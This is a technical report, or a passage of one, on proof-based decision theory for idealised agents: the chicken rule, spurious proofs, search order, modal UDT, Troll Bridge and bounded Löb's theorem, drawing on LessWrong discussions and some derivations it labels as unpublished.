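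S cannot prove Lemma 2, because the lemma is a claim that certain statements have no proof in S. If S could prove it, S could also prove the rest of the argument, including its conclusion that A()=1. S would then prove "A()≠2" as well, and step 1 would make the agent take both boxes. The agent therefore takes one box only because S cannot prove that it does. Slepnev writes that the oracle keeps determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". The result also holds when S is a theory as strong as ZFC, provided that the theory is sound.

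The rule also resolves the difficulty with theories of consequences. If the agent follows the rule, a sound S never refutes an action, so the theory for every action is consistent, even for actions the agent will not take. In a comment on the post, Nesov at first thought this had solved a long-standing problem, because it gives a counterfactual world for each action, starting from any system that is true of the actual world.

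Nesov soon became less impressed. Consistent theories can be had more easily by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse, where only a stronger system proves the equivalence. But this means finding every place where the agent's algorithm affects the world, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem. The chicken rule might let an agent make itself opaque to S through its own code, without anyone modifying the world from outside, though Nesov was unsure how far the idea could be taken. Consistency is also a modest requirement, because a consistent theory can still be wrong about what an action would lead to.

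One reader suggested a milder rule that drops step 1 and has the agent choose the best action among those that S has not refuted. Nesov replied that S's proofs would then determine the decision. If S proved that the agent takes the $5, S would also refute taking the $10, so the agent would take the $5 as the only option left. He called this fatalist decision-making, in which the agent works out what it will do from the laws of nature instead of working out what it should do. Under the chicken rule, a proof that the agent takes the $5 would lead the agent to do something else, so a sound S contains no such proof.

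### What an agent does without the rule

Benson-Tilsen works out exactly how an agent without the rule behaves. His agent, the one from the nine-line derivation, records the first utility that the oracle confirms for each action. He assumes that the utility depends only on the action taken and that PA proves the actual utility of each action.

His first result is that, for each action, the agent records either the utility the action actually yields or the utility the agent tries first. PA proves the actual utility, so the search stops there at the latest. If it stops earlier at a different number, PA has proved two utilities for the same action, so it proves that the agent doesn't take the action. PA then proves every utility for that action, including the one the agent tried first, so the agent must have stopped there. PA can carry out this argument too.

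In the five-and-ten problem, let *f*5 and *f*10 be the utilities that the agent tries first for the $5 note and the $10 note. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, apart from ties, the agent takes the $5 exactly when *f*10 is lower than both 5 and *f*5.

Suppose the condition holds, and suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. The agent then records *f*10 for the $10 note. For the $5 note, it records either 5 or *f*5, and both are higher than *f*10, so it takes the $5. Therefore, if PA proves "A()≠10", then A()≠10. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A()≠10". PA is sound, so the agent takes the $5.

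Now suppose the condition fails but the agent takes the $5 anyway. The implication about the $5 note has a true premise, so the agent must have recorded the true value, 5. It cannot have recorded 10 for the $10 note, or it would have taken that note, so it must have recorded *f*10, and *f*10 must be below 5. Since the condition fails, *f*5 is lower than *f*10. PA can verify that the agent records *f*10 for the $10 note, so it can prove that if "A()≠5" were provable, the agent would record the lower number *f*5 for the $5 note and take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A()≠5". Since PA is sound, the agent does not take the $5, which contradicts the assumption.

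| First tried for the $5 | First tried for the $10 | Is the second number below both 5 and the first? | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes | $5 |
| 10 | 3 | Yes | $5 |
| 0 | 10 | No | $10 |
| 5 | 7 | No | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | No | $10 |

The first row is the case from the nine-line derivation. In the last row, the agent begins with the highest possible utility for both notes. To record 10 for the $5 note, it would need a PA proof that taking the $5 implies a utility of 10, which exists only if PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the $5. The agent therefore records 5 for that note and 10 for the other.

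For more than two actions, Benson-Tilsen says that one action dominates another if its actual utility and its first-tried utility are both higher than the other's first-tried utility. An action is safe if it dominates every action with higher actual utility and no action with lower actual utility dominates it. He proves that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it. A single pass through the list of actions finds it, so anyone who knows the actual utilities and the first entry in each search order can predict the agent's choice without examining any proofs.

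### Highest outcomes first

Benson-Tilsen's corollary concerns a designer who knows the possible actions and utilities but not which utility each action yields. To guarantee the best available result, the designer must make the agent try the highest possible utility first for every action. If there is no highest utility, a symbol ∞, treated as larger than every number, can take its place.

This order works because one action dominates another only if its actual utility is higher than the utility the agent tries first for the other. If the agent always starts with the highest possible utility, no actual utility can exceed it, so no action dominates any other. The only safe action is then the one that is actually best.

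To see why other orders fail, suppose the lowest first-tried utility of any action is 3, while higher utilities are possible. If another action actually yields 5, it dominates the action with the 3, and the agent never takes that action even if it would yield a million. The designer cannot rule this out without knowing the payoffs.

The word "only" in the corollary is slightly too strong, because a different order can also work, depending on how ties are broken. Suppose 0 and 10 are the only possible utilities, the second of two actions wins ties, and the agent tries 10 first for the first action and 0 first for the second. By Benson-Tilsen's criterion, this agent also gets the best available result whatever the payoffs are. The exception disappears if a utility of 5 is also possible, since the first action can then yield 5 and dominate a second action that yields 10.

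Trying the highest utility first amounts to playing chicken. U() never returns ∞, so PA proves "A()=*a* implies U()=∞" exactly when it proves that the agent does not take *a*. The agent's first query about each action is therefore equivalent to the query in step 1 of the 2011 agent. If the oracle returned yes for any action, the agent would record ∞ for it and then take an action with that record, which PA had proved the agent would not take.

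Best-first search uses the same idea in a simpler program. The agent looks for a proof that any of its actions leads to the highest utility, then goes on to the next highest, and acts on the first proof it finds. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, applies this method to Newcomb's problem, where the best conceivable outcome is to get the contents of both boxes, then the million alone, then the thousand alone. The agent's first three questions are enough:

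| Question to the oracle | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does taking one box provably yield the contents of both? | No | A proof would refute one-boxing, and the agent would then take one box |
| Does taking both boxes provably yield the contents of both? | No | A proof would refute two-boxing, and the agent would then take both |
| Does taking one box provably yield the million alone? | Yes | The proof uses only the equations for the world |

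The agent takes one box at the third question. The first two questions are about outcomes the world cannot produce, and they serve the same purpose as the chicken rule.

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2017), rewrote this kind of agent in provability logic, a logic for reasoning about □. The resulting agent is called modal UDT. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation with a world that pays 10 for one action and 5 for the other. Let *a* mean "the agent takes the first action" and *u* mean "the utility is 10". The world is *u* ↔ *a*, and the agent is *a* ↔ □(*a* → *u*), since it takes the first action only if that action provably yields 10. Substituting the first formula into the second gives *a* ↔ □(*a* → *a*). Since *a* → *a* is trivially provable, *a* is true. Such circular definitions always have a solution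 as long as the agent's formula refers to actions and outcomes only inside boxes. This condition fits an agent that can reason about its world but cannot run it. The truth of the resulting formulas is decidable, so an ordinary program can calculate what this oracle-equipped agent does.

In the comments on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev observed that the new version had no chicken rule and that he couldn't remember why they had needed one. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent needs the rule as a separate check because it looks for only one utility per action, so it never finds the absurdly high ones that would make it take a refuted action. Abram Demski added that an agent that keeps the best proved outcome has a chicken rule built in, since a refuted action provably leads to every outcome, including the best.

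The two methods aren't quite equivalent. Fallenstein pointed out that best-first search can leave some spurious proofs in place. If a five-and-ten agent asks about the $10 note before the $5 note, the answer to its first question is yes. PA can then prove that the agent takes the $10, and so also that taking the $5 implies a utility of 10. This does no harm, because the agent either gets the highest possible utility or finds no spurious proofs. But it makes the theory of consequences for the $5 note contradictory, whereas the explicit rule keeps every theory consistent. Anyone who wants to work out what would have followed from the other action therefore needs the explicit rule.

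### A check in a weaker system

In the 2011 agent, the same system S supplies both the proofs for the chicken rule in step 1 and the proofs about utilities in step 2. A designer might want to use separate systems, perhaps because PA is too weak to evaluate some action and a stronger system could do it. Strengthening step 2 alone is a mistake, as shown by the following derivation, which was worked out for this report and is not a published result.

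Let T be PA plus the soundness of PA, meaning the axiom "if PA proves P, then P" for every arithmetical statement P. Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem, checks the chicken rule in PA, and then searches for utilities in T. As in the nine-line derivation, it first tries utility 5 for the $5 note and utility 0 for the $10 note.

| Line | What T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chicken rule never fires | If PA proved "A()≠*a*" and the agent returned *a*, PA would have proved a falsehood, contrary to the axioms of T |
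| 2 | The agent records 5 for the $5 note | T proves "A()=5 implies U()=5", and the agent tries 5 first |
| 3 | If T proves "A()=5", the agent records 0 for the $10 note | T would also prove "A()≠10", and so "A()=10 implies U()=0", which the agent tries first |
| 4 | If T proves "A()=5", then A()=5 | Lines 1 to 3: the agent gets past the check and prefers 5 to 0 |
| 5 | A()=5 | Line 4 and Löb's theorem for T |

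T is sound, so the agent takes the $5. The chicken rule doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether PA proves "A()≠10", and the proof is in T. PA cannot prove "A()≠10" because it cannot rule out that the chicken rule fires.

The failure requires much less than full soundness. If the agent checks the $10 note first, T in step 2 can be PA+1, which is PA with one added axiom stating that PA is consistent. If PA proved "A()≠10", it could also prove that the check makes the agent take the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 therefore proves that the check does not fire for the $10 note. If the check fired for the $5 note, the agent would take the $5, so line 4 still follows.

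To be certain that the rule protects it, the agent must check the rule in a system that proves everything T, the system in step 2, proves. If T then proved "A()≠*a*", the checking system would prove it too, the rule would fire, and the checking system would be unsound. An agent that adopts stronger axioms to evaluate its options must therefore strengthen its chicken rule too. An agent can safely check the rule in ZFC and evaluate its actions in the weaker system PA, provided that ZFC is sound. In best-first search, one system answers every question, so the checking system cannot be weaker than the one that evaluates actions.

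### Deliberate ignorance

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying even though his own corollary supports it. The agent appears to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose, which is odd to require of an ideal reasoner. He replies that this ignorance may be unavoidable for an agent with access to every consequence of its axioms. He offers the corollary as slight evidence for this, and takes it as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logical facts.

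Keeping the action unprovable may not be enough if the agent can prove something that goes with it. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number 5 or 10 just before it takes the corresponding note. Brain scans might allow a proof that the agent will picture the 5, without any prior proof about which note it takes. Since taking the $10 implies picturing the 10, supposing that the agent takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any claim about utility follows. The post argues that the chicken rule cannot prevent this, because the proof is about what the agent pictures rather than which note it takes.

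This argument fails against an agent with an oracle. If S proves that the agent pictures only the $5, and that taking the $10 implies picturing the $10, then S proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The order of derivation doesn't matter, because the oracle covers everything S proves. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, so a sound S cannot prove both statements. S must therefore be unable to decide any statement it can prove equivalent to the action, such as one about a mental image or the guess of a provably perfect predictor. The post also objects more broadly that the rule is a hack, which avoids one particular contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual, and that objection still stands.

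A commenter on the 2011 post raised a related problem with Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. If a traveller already in town adds the rescue to its axioms and trusts the driver's accuracy, S proves that the traveller does not refuse to pay, and the chicken rule then makes it refuse. An accurate driver would have foreseen this and left the traveller in the desert. An updateless agent can avoid this problem because it chooses a policy before conditioning on what it sees, so it never adds the rescue to its axioms and S has no such proof.

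The same commenter wanted an agent that could safely prove its own decision in advance. His version first searches the world for calls that provably return the same value as A(). It then replaces all of them with each candidate action in turn, compares the results, and returns the best candidate. Because it puts an action into the world's code instead of assuming that A() returns it, a proof of "A()=1" causes no problem. Another reader thought this would work if every step were valid, but doubted the first step, which goes through all the calls that might be copies of the agent. The proposal lets the agent know its own action again, but it requires a list of places to look for copies, and material conditionals were attractive because they don't require one.

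### Whether the agent would keep the rule

Benson-Tilsen also leaves open whether an agent would delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. Step 1 seems unnecessary, because it never returns anything in a sound system. A small example, again worked out for this report, suggests that the decision depends on the strength of the agent's own proof system.

Suppose an agent must hand the five-and-ten problem to one of two successors. Both search for utilities in PA, in the order that favours the $5, but only one has the chicken rule, which it checks in PA. PA proves that the successor without the rule takes the $5, since this is the last line of the nine-line derivation. PA does not prove that the successor with the rule takes the $10. If it did, it would also prove that this successor doesn't take the $5, and the rule would then make the successor take the $5. An agent that reasons in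 PA can therefore prove a utility of exactly 5 for deleting the rule, but only "5 or 10" for keeping it. Slepnev's 2011 agent requires an exact utility for every action, so it would give up.

An agent whose system proves that PA is sound can show that the successor with the rule takes the $10, so it keeps the rule. This does not fully answer Benson-Tilsen, because the agent needs its own chicken rule, checked in a system at least as strong as the one it uses to compare the successors. It can prove that the rule helps a weaker successor, but not that it helps one as strong as itself.

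### Probabilities in place of proofs

The rule is hard to carry over to agents that use probabilities. In the version that Benson-Tilsen discusses, the agent has a probability distribution over complete theories of the world and evaluates a policy by conditioning on the statement that its algorithm follows that policy. Refuted actions have probability zero, so the obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability zero. Demski made a similar suggestion in the comments on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* and noted that the rule would be useful to such agents even if best-first search has made it unnecessary for agents that rely on proofs.

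Benson-Tilsen warns that the rule may not be enough in a framework that Paul Christiano and others developed for assigning probabilities to logical statements. It may only raise the probability of a neglected action from zero to an infinitesimal amount. The agent could then condition on the action, but its estimate would depend entirely on whatever strange circumstances led it to take the action in those rare cases.

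A reader of the 2011 post tried to avoid zero probabilities from the start by having the agent reason as if there were a small probability *p* that a program that acts at random had replaced any given agent. This has the same difficulty as giving the agent a small random chance of a different action. Slepnev thought it too strong to assume that the agent and the predictor's copy are always replaced together, and he did not think the idea would work in Newcomb's problem if the replacements were independent. He was right, because the agent's action then carries no information about the copy's. If the copy takes one box with probability *q*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever *p* is, as causal decision theory recommends.

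Demski suggested another approach, which keeps best-first search but has the agent look for proofs that an action guarantees at least a certain expected utility, rather than proofs of an exact utility. The agent then takes the action with the highest proved bound. This would work in many worlds where it can't prove an exact expected value. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can also prove any bound for that action, so the built-in chicken rule still works. But Demski suspected that the method was unrealistic because it doesn't use the approaches to logical uncertainty that others had proposed.

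## Consequences judged in worlds where arithmetic is inconsistent

The chicken rule never fires if the agent's proof system is sound, but it still has a drawback. The agent needs to know what would follow if it took an action it rejects, and the rule makes it judge those consequences in worlds where arithmetic is inconsistent. Describing these worlds requires one more concept from logic, the model.

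### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

A model of PA is a collection of objects, with a zero, a next-number operation, addition and multiplication, in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model, but there are others. Suppose we add a new name *c* to PA, with the axioms "*c* is greater than 0", "*c* is greater than 1", "*c* is greater than 2" and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and any finite set of them is true if *c* is a large enough ordinary number, so adding them doesn't lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model, so the extended theory has one. This is also a model of PA, and in it *c* is larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such objects non-standard numbers.

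The completeness theorem also implies that PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model of PA. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* applies to PA, a consistent PA does not prove its own consistency. So "PA is inconsistent" must be true in some model. In that model, some number fits the arithmetical definition of "a code for a PA proof of 0=1". This number must be non-standard, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it encodes no such proof. Nobody could write out the "proof" it encodes. The model itself contains no contradiction. "PA proves 0=1" is true in it, but "0=1" is false.

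If PA proves "A()=*a* implies U()=*u*", then U() returns *u* in every model of PA in which the agent takes *a*. When the agent actually takes a different action, all of these models are non-standard. At least one exists, because under the chicken rule a sound system never proves that the agent doesn't take *a*.

Suppose, as is ordinarily the case, that PA proves a utility for each action. In any model where the rule does not fire, the agent records the same utilities as it does in reality, because a proof of a second utility for some action would refute that action and make the rule fire. The agent therefore makes the same choice. So if it takes a rejected action in some model, it does so because the rule has fired, and "PA proves that the agent does not take this action" is true in that model.

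### What follows if the rule fires

Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out that the rule can apply to *a*, the first action the agent checks, only if S is inconsistent. If S refutes *a*, it can also prove that the rule makes the agent return *a*.

The commenter who found this argument thought it would carry over to later actions. Another commenter tried it for the second action, *b*, and got a weaker result. Suppose S proves "A()≠*b*", and let S+1 be S with the added axiom that S is consistent. S+1 proves that the rule does not fire on *a*, since that would make S inconsistent. It also verifies the proof of "A()≠*b*", so it proves that the rule fires on *b* and that the agent returns *b*. But S+1 also proves "A()≠*b*", because S does, so S+1 is inconsistent, though S may be consistent.

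The converse holds too. If S is inconsistent, it proves everything, and the rule fires on *a*. If S is consistent but S+1 is not, then S proves its own inconsistency. S therefore proves that the rule fires on *a* and that the agent does not take *b*, and so the rule fires on *b*. For an agent with two actions that searches in PA, this covers every model:

| What is true in the model | What the rule does | What the agent returns |
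|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | Fires on the first action checked | The first action |
| PA is consistent, but PA+1 is not | Fires on the second action checked | The second action |
| PA+1 is consistent | Does not fire | Whatever the search for utilities recommends |

The real world belongs in the last row of the table. If the agent rejects the action it checks first, it judges that action by models in which PA is inconsistent. If it rejects the other action, it judges that one by models in which PA is consistent but PA+1 is not.

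This is harmless in most of the worlds discussed so far. The $10 note is worth $10 in every model, because the code for the payoff does not refer to proofs. Problems arise when something in the world depends on what PA can prove.

### A note that is worth less if PA refutes taking it

Fallenstein constructed a simple case by changing the five-and-ten problem. His version has three ranked outcomes, for which payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 will do:

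```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    if PA proves "A()≠10": return 0
    return 10
```

A program that always takes the $10 note gets $10. PA proves only truths, so it does not prove that this program leaves the note. Modal UDT, which uses a best-first search, takes the $5.

The argument again uses Löb's theorem, this time applied to the statement D, "A()=10 implies U()=0". Suppose that PA proves D and the agent takes the $10. PA easily proves that taking the $5 yields 5, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent must therefore have taken the $10 because PA proved that doing so yields 10 or 5. Either result conflicts with D, so PA also proves "A()≠10". By the code of U(), the payoff is then 0. So if D is provable, D is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves D by Löb's theorem. The agent then expects a payoff of 0 from the $10 and takes the $5.

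In every model where the agent takes the $10, it does so because PA "proves" that it won't. The note is worthless under exactly this condition, which is false in reality.

Fallenstein worried that nothing warns of the error. He compared this case with a world that rewards one action if PA is consistent and the other if it is not. PA proves no utility for either action in that world, so a bad choice there is unsurprising. In the five-and-ten variant, PA proves exactly one utility for each action and refutes neither. Slepnev's definition of optimality relative to a system therefore applies, and taking the $5 is optimal under that definition.

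Somebody can always write a world that defeats a given agent, for instance one that punishes whatever that agent does and rewards anything else. Fallenstein found such worlds less troubling than this example, because a world built around the agent's algorithm would still have punished it if it had chosen differently. Here, it seems that the agent could have done better by choosing differently. The example also depends on the agent and the world using the same proof system. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 gets the $10, but a world that uses PA+1 defeats that agent too.

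### Two agents that check in different orders

In 2013, a LessWrong user called Karl showed that the order in which step 1 checks the actions can matter a great deal when two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both are copies of Slepnev's 2011 agent, except that one checks defecting first and the other checks cooperating first. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player less than 5, and mutual defection gives each player less than that but more than 0.

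Either agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Against each other, the two behave like this in the models where the rule fires:

| What is true in the model | Agent that checks defecting first | Agent that checks cooperating first |
|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | Defects, gets 5 | Cooperates, gets 0 |
| PA is consistent, but PA+1 is not | Cooperates, gets 0 | Defects, gets 5 |

Karl used only the models in which PA is inconsistent. Whatever PA proves must be true in those models, so the only utility that the agent checking defection first could prove for defecting is 5. If this agent completed its proofs, it would record 5 and defect. Because PA is sound, the agent would actually get 5, so its opponent would have to cooperate. But the only utility the opponent could prove for cooperating is 0, and defecting always yields more than that, so the opponent does not cooperate. The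 agent that checks defection first therefore cannot complete its proofs, and it gives up.

The second row of the table, which Karl did not use, shows that the opponent gives up too. The only utility it could prove for defecting is 5. If it proved that, it would defect and have to get 5 from an agent that has already given up.

His general result is about the first action checked, *a*. If U() returns *u* in any model where PA is inconsistent, the agent can never prove "A()=*a* implies U()=*v*" for any *v* other than *u*. The only utility it can possibly prove for *a* is therefore the one *a* has in such a model. If two such models give different utilities, it can't prove any utility for *a*.

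One of the repairs commenters proposed was to drop the chicken rule. The agent would look through all theorems of the form "A()=*a* implies U() is at least *u*", take the action with the highest *u*, and report an error if there was no highest. Karl replied that, by Löb's theorem, PA proves that this agent reports an error. If PA proved that the agent reports an error, it would also prove that the agent takes none of the actions, and so would prove arbitrarily high lower bounds on U() for each one. There would then be no highest *u*, and the agent would report an error.

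The same commenter then suggested going through PA's theorems in sequence and acting on the first one that refuted any action, to avoid having to order the actions. Two agents might still enumerate the theorems differently. Karl thought the idea could work if PA could prove that both would always stop at the same action, but he doubted that any redesign would remove the underlying difficulty. There will always be a model in which PA proves everything, and the agent's behaviour will depend on what it does in that model.

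Another reply was that the 2011 result claimed cooperation only between identical agents, and that it isn't obvious an agent should cooperate with a slightly altered copy when it can't prove that the copy will reciprocate. This is a fair defence of the theorem but a less convincing one of the agent. The agent fails to reach a decision rather than defecting out of caution, and it fails only because of the order in which two programs run a check that never succeeds.

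### Troll Bridge

The best-known problem of this kind is about a traveller who wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the traveller crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Demski describes the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent:

```
def U():
    if A() == "stay": return 0
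    if PA is inconsistent: return -10
    return 10
```

The agent takes the action with the highest provable utility. With crossing first in the order of questions, one can write it like this:

```
def A():
    for u in (10, 0):
        if PA proves "A()=cross implies U()=u": return "cross"
        if PA proves "A()=stay implies U()=u":  return "stay"
    return "stay"
```

PA is consistent, so anyone who crosses gets 10, but the agent stays because PA proves that crossing leads to −10. Let C be the statement "A()=cross implies U()=−10". PA proves each line below, and lines 2 to 4 also use the two assumptions made in line 1.

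| Line | What PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose □C and A()=cross. Then PA proves that crossing yields 10, or that it yields 0 | The agent crosses only if it finds such a proof |
| 2 | □(A()≠cross) | Both utilities conflict with the −10 in C |
| 3 | □(A()=cross) | By line 2, crossing provably yields 10, so the agent's first question gets the answer yes, and PA can verify this |
| 4 | PA is inconsistent, so U()=−10 | Lines 2 and 3, and the troll's rule |
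| 5 | □C → C | Lines 1 to 4 |
| 6 | C | Line 5 and Löb's theorem |

The post's version of the argument applies Löb's theorem earlier, while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this is not valid in general. From "X implies that if B is provable, then B", one cannot conclude "X implies B". The version in the table avoids this problem by discharging both suppositions first, then applying the theorem to the whole implication C.

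PA also proves that staying yields 0, and because it is sound it proves nothing better for crossing. So the agent stays.

An explicit chicken rule does not help if it checks crossing first. The agent can now cross in two ways. If the rule fires on crossing, PA is inconsistent by the lemma above, and the bridge blows up. If the agent gets past the rule and crosses because of a proved utility of 10 or 0, then □C again gives □(A()≠cross), so the rule would already have fired. Either way □C implies C, and Löb's theorem gives the same result.

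The outcome changes if the agent checks staying first. A short calculation shows this, though it is not a published result. If PA is inconsistent, the rule makes the agent stay. PA can prove this, so it proves that the agent crosses only if PA is consistent, and therefore that "A()=cross implies U()=10". The agent crosses and gets 10. The same happens without an explicit rule if the best-first search checks staying before crossing.

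A reply under *Troll Bridge* argues that the proof works regardless of the order of the questions. But if the question about staying comes first, the argument shows only that PA would prove its own inconsistency, which is weaker than PA being inconsistent and does not set off the troll.

It is too early to call this a solution. When another commenter noticed that the result depends on the agent's default action, Demski replied that one can adjust the troll to match the agent, since the troll is meant to punish crossing for a bad reason. A troll that blows up the bridge whenever PA proves "A()≠cross" defeats the agent in either order. This is Fallenstein's example with the bridge in place of the $10 note.

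### The bridge with probabilities

Demski accepts that a proof-based agent has a reason to stay, because it acts on what it can prove and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. This reason does not apply to an agent that weighs risks. If such an agent assigns probability *p* to PA being consistent, crossing should be worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one half.

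In the probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability zero to anything that its logic refutes. It follows these rules in order:

1. If crossing has probability zero, cross.
2. If staying has probability zero, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

Rules 1 and 2 are a chicken rule for probabilities. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of rule 1.

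Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Rule 3 would make it stay, so it can only have crossed because of rule 1. The bridge therefore blows up and the payoff is −10. As before, Löb's theorem turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to −10. The agent is then sure that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, although it has not ruled out crossing. It gives probability to crossing only in cases where rule 1 applies.

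The size of the loss makes almost no difference to this agent's choice. If the loss were only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk should cross unless it thought the chance of safety was below about one in ten million. This agent still doesn't cross, because it gives that chance no weight.

The problem remains even if the agent learns from experience. Demski connects the chicken rule to random exploration, a common technique in which a learning system occasionally tries an action at random. A rule that takes any action whose probability falls below a small threshold lies between the two. Each of these gives the agent some basis for judging actions it would otherwise never take. But a troll can treat exploration as another bad reason for crossing and blow up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore. According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely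 for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it notices the proof from Löb's theorem and stops. The post gives no derivation for this case, so the only support for the claim is Demski's assertion.

A learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this failure if it starts out optimistic enough. It then crosses and keeps crossing, because no proof forces it to revise its expectations. If it starts out pessimistic, it may never learn to cross, because every exploratory crossing ends badly.

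### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

Several readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One put it roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and I had better not cross. Another pointed out that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. On this view, the agent has reasoned correctly about the kind of agent it is, and it is not at fault for lacking the logical certainty it wants, because none is available.

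Those who think the agent is wrong can accept everything said about the observer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* discusses a version without the troll, in which one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while the other yields 5. It traces the error to the step from "the agent takes this action" to "its proof search must have succeeded". This inference is valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause, because the search causes the action. When we ask what an action would lead to, we normally hold its causes fixed.

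Demski compares the agent to a follower of evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news. In the standard counterexample, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. The theory is usually taken to advise against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. The proof-based agent likewise treats its own action as an observation, and crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent.

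Demski also objects that the reasoning is circular, using chess as an example. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the following moves, so the move must be bad. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that a bad-looking move can be a legitimate reason to expect more bad moves, but maintained that this makes no sense if the move looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after making it. He also conceded that the proof-based agent's reasoning might be legitimate, since it has an independent reason not to cross, which is that it can't prove the bridge safe.

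The probabilistic agent has no such reason, and the case against it is much stronger. It could treat crossing as a calculated risk, but it becomes certain of disaster through a proof that works only because the agent would accept it. Some defenders of the proof-based theory still call the problem unfair and say the agent may reasonably treat PA's consistency as depending on its action. Demski says his verdict on the proof-based theory depends almost entirely on this point.

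To cross, the agent must be able to expect something other than what is provable. Demski favours expectations learned from experience, so that an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges could expect 10 despite the proof. A commenter asked how far one could trust an agent elsewhere if it sets aside a proof in its own system. Demski accepted this drawback because any agent whose expectations follow every provable implication will refuse to cross.

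Simply dropping the chicken rule would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers far more common than troll bridges. He leaves open whether someone will find a different way to reject spurious proofs, perhaps through a full theory of what would follow from actions not taken, or whether Troll Bridge is too hard and agents that reason logically will remain vulnerable to it.

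## Proof length limits and other conditionals

An agent can deal with spurious proofs without a chicken rule, and so without judging its options by what happens when such a rule fires. One way is to restrict which proofs count, usually by length, as Slepnev's original 2010 agent already did. Another is to change the statements the agent tries to prove, so that a false premise no longer leads to spurious proofs.

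### Why the 2010 agent stops searching

Slepnev's agent goes through every proof up to a maximum length and then takes the action with the largest utility it has found. The search needs a limit because the agent cannot identify the largest utility until the search ends. The limit guarantees that the agent halts, but it may halt without finding a useful proof. When a reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* pointed this out, Slepnev suggested that the agent could then return a random action, or zero.

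The limit also keeps the agent from learning its own action too early. If a proof of "A()≠1" left room for one more step within the limit, the agent would also find an absurd utility for action 1. It would then take action 1 because of that utility, even though PA had proved that it does not. A sound system therefore has no such proof. PA does prove which actions the agent rejects, since the agent halts, but those proofs are all close to the limit or longer than it.

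This protection depends on both the proof length limit and the rule of taking the largest utility. Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten agent also searches for a limited time, but it takes the $5 because it acts on a single suitable proof.

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev criticises his earlier limit as a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program. The program determines what each action leads to, but not whether a thousand symbols are enough to prove it. The agent misses the natural proofs if the limit is low, and may work out a predictor's guess before it acts if the limit is high. For any limit, somebody can write a world whose natural proofs are longer. Removing the limit doesn't help an agent without an oracle, because it must then act before it has seen every proof. It may find a spurious proof first and make its conclusion true by acting on it.

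A length limit also makes the agent's choice depend on how the world program is written. As one reader of the 2010 post observed, an agent with finite resources can prove different things about two programs that compute the same function. For example, one version of the five-and-ten world might pay out directly, while another first runs a long calculation that doesn't affect the payout. An agent whose limit lies between the lengths of the two natural proofs can evaluate the $10 note in the first version but not in the second.

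The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with the length limit. Another reader doubted that the algorithm could run even on Slepnev's toy version of Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev agreed that it was completely impractical. He thought a "listener", which accepts proofs from sources such as game theory books, might be more realistic. But his 2012 example, in which a program passes the agent only a harmful proof, shows that relying on proofs from outside sources can be dangerous.

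### Löb's theorem for finite searches

The nine-line derivation of the $5 choice used an oracle, and Löb's theorem says only that a certain proof exists. One might hope that this proof is always too long for a real agent to find. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that this hope is mistaken. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "the agent with search limit k takes the $5". A simple case of the theorem is:

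**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Suppose PA proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. Then there is a number K such that PA proves p(k) for every k greater than K.

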